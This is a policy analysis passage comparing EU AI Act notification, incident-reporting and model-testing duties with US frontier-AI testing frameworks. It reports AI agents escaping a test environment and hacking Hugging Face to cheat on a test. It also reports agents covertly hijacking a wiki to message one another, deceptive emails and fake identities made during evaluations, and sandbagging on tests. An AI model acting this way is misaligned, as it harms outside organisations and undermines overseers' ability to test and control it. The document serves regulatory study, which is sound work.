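Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the systemic-risk threshold or the developer learns that it will. If a company decides on 1 March to do a training run that will exceed the threshold, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if it doesn't plan to release the model until autumn. If a company exceeds the threshold unexpectedly, for example by training an existing model further, the two weeks start on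 the day the model exceeds it.

The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, in practice mainly an estimate of training compute. The developer can add arguments for an exemption. If the developer sends no notice, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic-risk model once it finds out. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

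Both the Article 52 notice and the American reports were meant to inform a government about a powerful model before its release. The European notice is a single message about a model's legal status, whereas the American scheme would have produced a continuing record of training, security and hardware. The AI Act does not require owners of computing clusters to report, so the Commission depends more on developers to notify it.

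### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report must include possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

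- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition covers indirect harm. If a user were injured by following a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, the injury could be a serious incident. The definition excludes near misses, such as a model's failed attempt to disable a power grid, because they cause none of the listed harms.

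Because legislators wrote one definition of "serious incident" for two reporting duties, it refers to AI systems even though Article 55 applies to developers of models. Under Article 73, providers of AI systems report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission (2025) limited its draft guidance on Article 73 to high-risk systems and left out the duty on models. Model developers therefore have less official guidance on what Article 55 requires and rely heavily on the Code of Practice.

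### Deadlines and contents under the Code

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines in days. These deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough.

| Type of harm | Deadline for the initial report | Named in the Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
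| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

Developers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because a quick warning can help other companies stop an attack that is still spreading. It can also take longer to establish whether a model contributed to someone's death.

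In the initial report, the signatory gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the available evidence of its involvement. The signatory also explains how it has responded and what it recommends the authorities do. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two items that can follow later: a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, and patterns from earlier monitoring, such as data on near misses. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

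While an incident is unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved when the signatory has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Signatories keep their records for at least five years. They can add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they still meet the first incident's deadlines.

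Signatories also have to look for incidents, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises as monitoring media reports, research papers and incident databases, and giving users and other companies a clear way to report problems. A developer that has not signed the Code still has to report serious incidents, but the only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay". The Commission would probably judge its delay against the Code's deadlines.

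### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the attack had come from its models.

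*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026) adds that no customer data was stolen.

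Hugging Face could report the break-in to the police, but it could not identify the models, which limited what anyone could do to prevent another break-in. This is a strong reason to require developers as well as victims to report incidents.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether it was required to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, consider the question unresolved.

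The first difficulty is that the attack may not have caused a qualifying type of harm. Nobody died or was injured, and the attack did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, but it is doubtful whether this amounts to serious harm to property. However, Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

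OpenAI also signed the whole Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could still have argued that a breach needs reporting only if it also causes one of the harms in Article 3(49), since under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading. This argument is weak for a signatory because it would make the separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches almost redundant. It would be stronger for a company that never signed the Code.

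The models' legal status is a bigger obstacle. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty, since the test was internal and the model unreleased. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* supports part of this argument, attributing the intrusion primarily to a research model that the company used only internally.

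DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* replies that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe and that its developer must report serious incidents. This argument holds only if Sol contributed to the harm and was already on the EU market. The second condition needs checking, because OpenAI was still rolling out GPT-5.6 that summer and had restricted access to it for two weeks, according to De Mooy.

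The research model may also have been covered. If it came from the same large training run as a released model, the Commission would treat the two as one model, so the research model would not count as unreleased. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a contained test.

On balance, OpenAI had good reasons to report, but the duty to do so is much less clear than it should be for an event of this kind. Developers run their most demanding tests before release, often with safeguards reduced, and a model can harm outsiders during those tests as well as after release. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights. He wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents during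 testing, through the Code, guidance on Article 55, or a separate mechanism.

### When the report was due, and Benifei's complaint

If the duty applied, OpenAI had to report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate. The initial report was due five days after OpenAI learned that its models were involved. If it learned this on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its notice, the deadline was 21 July, the day of OpenAI's own announcement. If OpenAI filed on 21 July and had not yet resolved the incident, updates were due by 18 August and 15 September.

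Under the American rule proposed in 2024, developers would instead have included the same events in a report for the July-to-September quarter, filed after the quarter ended. That schedule suits training plans but is far too slow for a cyberattack.

Brando Benifei, a rapporteur who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). He also called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

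A Commission official gave a different account on 31 July. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes the official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". Both accounts may be accurate. Developers report to the AI Office, not to Parliament, and the Act doesn't require them to inform the public, so members of Parliament could well have read the blog post first. An early private message may also not have contained everything the Code requires in an initial report. In October, according to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

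### Incidents that outsiders found first

A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident has little effect if the developer does not notice the incident. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents wrote about 18,000 posts in two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September.

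Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had reported it but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI had not reported it. The Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third case, in which its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks.

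Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The legal definition allows this reading, since no one is known to have suffered serious harm in either case. But an agent quietly taking over a website may be an early sign of behaviour that later causes a serious incident. Under the Code, developers provide information on near misses only as part of a report on something worse. In September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

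### Federal reporting in late 2026

Fischer and Presta found at the end of November 2026 that no US federal law clearly required a developer to report that its model had escaped a test or attacked another company. Federal rules on cyber incidents exist for other purposes. For example, a 2022 law on critical infrastructure provides for operators to report major attacks on their systems to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. The law places that duty on the victim, who may not know which model was responsible.

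Developers therefore choose when to tell the federal government and what to disclose. Their handling of other incidents suggests that this leads to uneven disclosure. After one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, the company waited a month to inform the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The Code's staged reports address this problem by letting a developer send an incomplete account first and the root cause later. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

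State law fills part of the gap. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require reports within 72 hours. All three laws use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident, which depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it, so the shorter deadlines would have made no difference to the 2026 cases.

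Two federal bills would change the legal position. De Mooy describes one, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, as combining transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The other, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. That would address the American version of Benifei's complaint, since legislators would no longer have to rely on company announcements. But it would achieve little unless developers also had to report incidents to the department.

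Until Congress acts, the Commerce Department could add questions about incidents to a new survey, but the answers would arrive too late to help contain an attack.

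## Testing models before release

Testing before release is meant to find a dangerous ability before something goes wrong, whereas incident reports reach a government afterward. In the EU, developers of systemic-risk models must test their own models and send the results to the AI Office. In the United States, government agencies test models, but only those that developers agree to hand over.

| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order | AI Act and Code of Practice |
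|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, sometimes with staff from other agencies | Officials from several agencies | The developer, normally with independent external evaluators |
| What for | National security risks | Advanced cyber capabilities | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies |
| When | Before and after release | For up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | During development, with a full assessment before release |
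| Who sees the results | The government and the developer | The government, which shares assessments "as appropriate" | The developer and the AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| Is testing compulsory? | No | No | Yes, although developers can choose another method than the Code's |

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

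CAISI's agreements cover testing before a model's release, further assessments afterward, and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, because officials want to know what the model can do without them. A finished chatbot usually refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testing it may measure its refusals rather than its skill. That skill matters because users regularly find ways around refusals, and anyone who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

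Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which helps with subjects such as nuclear weapons, where the correct answers may be secret.

CAISI's remit is national security. In 2025 the Commerce Department listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks CAISI should focus on, so its tests can be broader than those under the June 2026 order. The findings go to the developer and the government. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can learn of a weakness and still release the model unchanged. CAISI published reports on its tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but the May 2026 announcement includes no commitment to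 publish results.

### The steps in the June 2026 order

The June 2026 order created a second route into government testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up, in consultation with White House advisers and the Commerce Department. Section 3, in the Federal Register text, has four steps:

1. Officials develop the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
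2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protect the model during that time.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

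The partners get early access because a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If a company that makes hospital software gets the model a few weeks before the public, it can find and repair flaws before criminals use the model to look for them. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that may need such tools.

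Section 3 does not set a standard that models must meet before release. The classified threshold only determines whether a model is covered, and the order does not specify what officials should do if their tests show that a covered model is extremely dangerous. Under the order alone, the developer could still release it on the planned date, although critics argue that other government pressure has turned the review into a licensing system.

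### When the 30 days end

Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the planned release to trusted partners, which normally comes before public release. Many summaries count back from public release instead, including Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) likewise describes previews before models "are released to the public".

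The release of GPT-5.6 shows the difference. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. Counting back from the partner release, a 30-day window would have opened on 27 May. Counting back from the public release, it would have opened on 9 June. (The order, signed on 2 June, was too new for either date to apply in practice.)

The gap was only 13 days in that case, but the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last. If a developer kept a model with partners for three months, the government's window would close three months before the model's public release. The developer could train it further in the meantime, and section 3 provides no second review.

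An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for it on 21 May because he feared it could "dull America's edge" in AI, according to The Next Web. Tom's Hardware reports that the final order cut the period to 30 days. The Next Web describes the review in the draft as mandatory, whereas other accounts describe it as voluntary. A three-month wait would have hurt developers, since a competitor can release a better model in that time. The shorter period hurts them less but leaves testers little time to investigate an unexpected result.

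### The framework finished in August 2026

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the text with a larger group. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as the companies with access to the details, and Forlini adds that various smaller companies attended.

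The companies could not take the document away. Axios reported in September that the White House had not let them scan or photograph it, so they were essentially relying on memory. Two companies could easily remember a requirement differently and would have no copy to check.

Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed. As well as limiting the framework to closed models, they described several rules for the review:

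- The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who has access to them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.
- Companies should submit models that are as close to public release as possible.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models once they have been released.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a heavy demand on developers, who use unreleased models for their own programming and research. But the order requires protection against insider risk while the government has a model, so the limit could instead apply to government employees. It is unclear from the published accounts which employees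 are meant.

The preference for nearly finished models lets officials test something close to what the public will use, and developers don't have to hand over every experimental version. But flaws found this late are expensive to fix, and the review cannot prevent accidents during development. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, before any review of a finished product could have taken place.

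Several basic points were still unclear in September, including how a developer should approach the government and who reviews the models. The list of trusted partners is also secret. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute tests leading American models.

The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, when Conner's article appeared. It seems to still be unpublished.

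### Which models the government has reviewed

Several reviews took place before the framework existed. In June 2026, the government worked with Anthropic on the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after placing them under export controls. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for officials. At their request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber before releasing it.

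OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Before the August meeting, Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way.

The government has not published a list of the models that have gone through the framework since August. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate, because it was the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. It is unclear whether Astra was tested under the framework, an older agreement with CAISI, or both.

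### What should stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark itself. A cyber benchmark consists of specific tasks, such as exploiting a certain kind of flaw or taking over a simulated company network. Publishing the tasks would help developers cheat and show foreign governments what worries the NSA. It would also give attackers material for training a model to hack.

These reasons apply much less to the procedure. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which office a developer should contact, how long a review lasts, or how officials choose partners. The threshold is secret and the order classifies the benchmarking process, but it does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a statement that gives no reason for the decision.

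Groups that rarely agree on AI policy have criticised the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-leaning and right-leaning groups wants the White House to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stronger federal rules, argues that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only the companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the system to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the new one.

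Companies outside the meetings have to decide whether to take part without knowing what they would be agreeing to. A smaller developer might stay out for that reason and then lose customers to competitors whose models have been through a government review.

Choosing partners in secret also creates an opportunity for favouritism. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria, outsiders would find it hard to detect or challenge.

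The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the benchmark classified. Because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, the first change would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations independently, while federal agencies kept the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for funding, although an extra assessor would take time and money. The second change would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. This would be easier to adopt because it needs no new testing capacity and reveals nothing about the tests.

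The AI Act's criteria for systemic-risk models are public, a contrast that Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) also draws. European developers and their critics can both read the criteria and argue about them, even though many test results stay confidential.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. As part of the evaluation, the developer must conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). The Act does not specify which tests to run or how well a model must perform on them. The Code of Practice gives more detail.

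Under the Code's safety and security chapter, published by the European Commission, signatories run quick, often automated evaluations of a model at chosen points during development, for example whenever training compute reaches a certain level. Before placing the model on the market, they carry out a full risk assessment with more demanding evaluations.

Developers can choose testing methods to suit the risk. A set of questions may be enough to test a model's knowledge of virology, while a hacking test might use a simulated network. In a human uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helps. For classified subjects, a developer can substitute questions that require similar knowledge. Signatories must also include open-ended testing, because a fixed list of tests covers only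 the dangers its writers thought of.

The evaluations have to meet scientific standards. The Code's examples include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and repeating tests under different conditions. Developers should also document how the test environment differs from real use. For example, a model that breaks into a simulated network may fail against a real company if the simulation left out security staff.

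### Four named risks

Every signatory must assess four specified risks. The tests in the last column are illustrations, since the Code leaves the choice to the developer.

| Risk | What the developer has to assess | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents much easier or more harmful | Compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model |
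| Cyber offence | Whether it enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks | Ask it to find and exploit flaws in a simulated network |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model | Give it an opportunity to copy itself or disable monitoring |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether it could strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers | Measure how far people's opinions change after long conversations with it |

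Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples such as threats to privacy, public mental health and democratic processes. They must keep the four named risks on their list, but can leave off any other risk that doesn't meet the definition of systemic risk.

The June 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities, for good reasons. Testers can often check objectively whether a model has broken into a computer, and the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than most developers do. Manipulation is much harder to measure, because a short experiment with volunteers is a poor guide to how an influence campaign would affect an electorate.

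Because the scope is narrow, the order's benchmark would miss a model that has modest hacking skills but might greatly help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could find that risk if the developer had an agreement with it and submitted the model. Under the Code, the developer has to look for the risk in any case.

### Eliciting a model's full capability

A dangerous model can look safe if testers write poor instructions, give it too little time, or withhold tools that an attacker would have. The Code therefore requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must match the abilities of likely attackers and the conditions in which people will use the model. They can do so by training the model further, improving the instructions,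 or allowing it more computation for each answer.

The number of attempts can have a large effect. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The second figure applies to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Some developers already report results this way. The Future of Life Institute found tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that measured success within five attempts, and cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text the model could generate.

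Signatories also have to guard against deception by the model. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Reading its written reasoning may reveal this, but a model could also underperform without writing down why. Testers can also train the model further on the task, because its score may jump sharply if it already had the ability.

### Time, access and outside evaluators

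Evaluation teams need suitable expertise, enough computing power and close access to the model. Depending on the test, that access can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. Those four weeks would take up nearly all of the American window. The developer's own team can start long before the model is finished.

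Signatories must normally also have independent external evaluators test the model. These evaluators cannot depend financially on the developer or let it control their conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions.

The first exception is for a model at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, typically a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. Its scores on suitable benchmarks must be no higher than the original's, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not know of any change that would materially increase the risk. The developer must make this comparison separately for each of the four risks, so a model could qualify for the exception on biological weapons and still need outside testing for cyber offence.

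Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as the safe reference, even if they never had a full assessment under the Code. This exception has quickly narrowed and now mainly helps developers of weaker models, because a new frontier model will score higher than those older models on almost any relevant benchmark.

The second exception applies when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts, such as an early public call for applicants. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organisations have both the technical skill and the security to handle an unreleased frontier model, so developers may need this exception. The AI Office will have to watch for companies that start looking for evaluators too late.

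### Who sees the results and who decides

Developers do not need government approval to release a model in the EU. Signatories of the Code decide for themselves whether a model's risks are acceptable, and may proceed only if they are. If a model fails its developer's criteria, the developer must add safeguards and reassess it, or restrict or withhold it. The Commission can also test models, but the Act does not make this a condition of release.

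The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must contain all the evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, an explanation of how the developer ran the tests, and its reasons for going ahead. The developer also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. A reader can use the samples to check whether a reported failure was a real inability or was caused by a badly written task.

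The developer must submit the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version at once. Officials may therefore receive the detailed results three weeks after people have started using the model. Under the American framework, officials run their own tests before release, so they can know more about a model at that point than European officials do.

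The public learns less, because the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories can remove sensitive details from the summary. After release, they must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similarly-safe exception applies. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

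### When tests cause incidents

Realistic tests can be dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a software-sharing website, and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off important safeguards.

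Nolan also describes an accident during testing of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured the test environment, which gave the model internet access. The model then found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes.

Both the CAISI agreements and the Code encourage testing with few safeguards, because the results are otherwise unreliable. This makes containment more important, and each additional evaluator adds another place where it can fail. The Code lets developers reduce this risk by having outside evaluators test on the developer's own premises or hardware. The American framework's secure storage and access logs should help prevent theft, but it is unclear whether the framework also has rules to stop a model from attacking other computers during a review.

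## Risk management, security and audits inside the company

The decision to release a model depends on both its test results and how much risk is acceptable. Someone has to set that level of risk, and someone else should check that the safeguards work. In both regimes, most of the people who do these jobs are working for the developer. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives them a detailed procedure, and the AI Office receives a record of how they followed it. The American Accord has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and it directs the reports to the company's own board.

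### The Code's procedure

The chapter covers only systemic-risk models. Its ten commitments include incident reporting and record-keeping. The rest form a procedure with these main steps:

| Step | What the developer starts with | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Its current and planned models | A written safety and security framework |
| Identification | The four named risks, plus research and past incidents | A list of risks, with scenarios for each |
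| Analysis | The scenarios, test results and outside information | An estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is |
| Acceptance | The estimates and the developer's risk tiers | A decision to go ahead or not |
| Safeguards | Any risk that is too high | Changes to the model or to who can use it, then a new analysis |
| Security | A list of likely attackers | Protection for the model's weights |
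| Model Report | The results of the earlier steps | A report to the AI Office |

The developer makes every decision in the table, including whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office can check the developer's reasoning, but usually sees it for a particular model only after the developer has decided to release that model.

### Writing the framework

The developer writes its own framework, which describes how it will assess risks, which results would make a risk unacceptable, what safeguards each level of danger requires, and who is responsible. The developer must also forecast when it will build a model that reaches a higher level of danger than any of its models so far. If governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead, the framework must explain how.

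The framework is due within four weeks of the developer notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model. A developer that sends its notice on 15 March has until 12 April, even if it plans to release the model in autumn. The developer sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it.

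Most leading developers had written similar frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. Signatories of the Code can now use their frameworks to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the frameworks have to meet the chapter's content requirements, and signatories have to give the regulator the full text.

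### From a list of risks to an estimate

The list always includes the four risks named in the Code. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a criminal group with little technical skill using the model to break into hospital networks.

The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It combines its own tests with information that doesn't depend on the model, such as research papers, records of past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews. The estimate can be a number, a position on a scale or a description in words.

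A simple calculation shows what such an estimate involves. Suppose 20 criminal groups a year try to break into a hospital network, and each has a 5% chance of success without the model. The expected number of successful attacks is one. If the model raises each group's chance to 15%, the expected number rises to three. If safeguards stop 16 of the groups from getting any useful help, the remaining four still have a 15% chance each, and the total is:

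16 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.4

The tests help estimate only one of these figures, the increase from 5% to 15%. The number of groups and the share that the safeguards stop are largely guesses, and small changes in either can affect the result more than a few points on a benchmark would. The calculation also doesn't settle whether releasing the model is acceptable if it means 1.4 attacks a year instead of one.

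### Risk tiers and the decision to go ahead

Developers sort models into risk tiers, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two tiers, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and already during development for Critical ones.

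Under the Code, a developer must define measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It can use other criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. It must justify its choices and include a safety margin for errors in the tests. For example, a tier might begin where a model takes over a simulated company network in 50% of attempts. If the test could understate the model's ability by ten percentage points, the developer should treat a model that succeeds in 42% of attempts as having reached the tier.

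A model that reaches a high tier can still be acceptable with strong enough safeguards. The developer has to judge the risks both individually and together. The Code sets no maximum for expected deaths, financial losses or successful attacks.

### Safeguards against misuse and theft

If a risk is too high, the developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or filter its inputs and outputs. It can also release the model in stages, starting with users it trusts. The safeguards have to withstand people trying to get around them. The developer then repeats the analysis with the safeguards in place.

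These measures do little against someone who steals the weights, so developers must also set a security goal naming the attackers their defences should stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal gangs, as well as insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. It should include foreign intelligence services if the company expects them to target its weights, but the Code leaves that judgement to the company. Anthropic's security standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop most criminal groups, but not the most capable state attackers.

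Typical measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, background checks on staff, and security reviews by outsiders. The chapter treats the model itself as an insider that might copy its own weights or sabotage the company's work, so developers have to isolate the model from other systems where necessary. The break-in at Hugging Face showed how such isolation can fail.

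The duty to protect the weights doesn't apply if the model is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little. The duty also ends when the developer publishes the weights, but the developer has to show in its risk assessment that publication is acceptable.

### The Model Report

Besides the test results and the reasons for going ahead, the Model Report describes the model's abilities and tendencies, how the developer intends it to behave, how people are likely to use it, and what safeguards and security measures are in place. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. A developer that used no outside evaluators has to explain why.

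The justification is probably the most useful part for the AI Office. In it, the developer must describe its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For example, if a company argues that its model is safe because users cannot remove a filter, a published method of removing the filter would undermine that argument.

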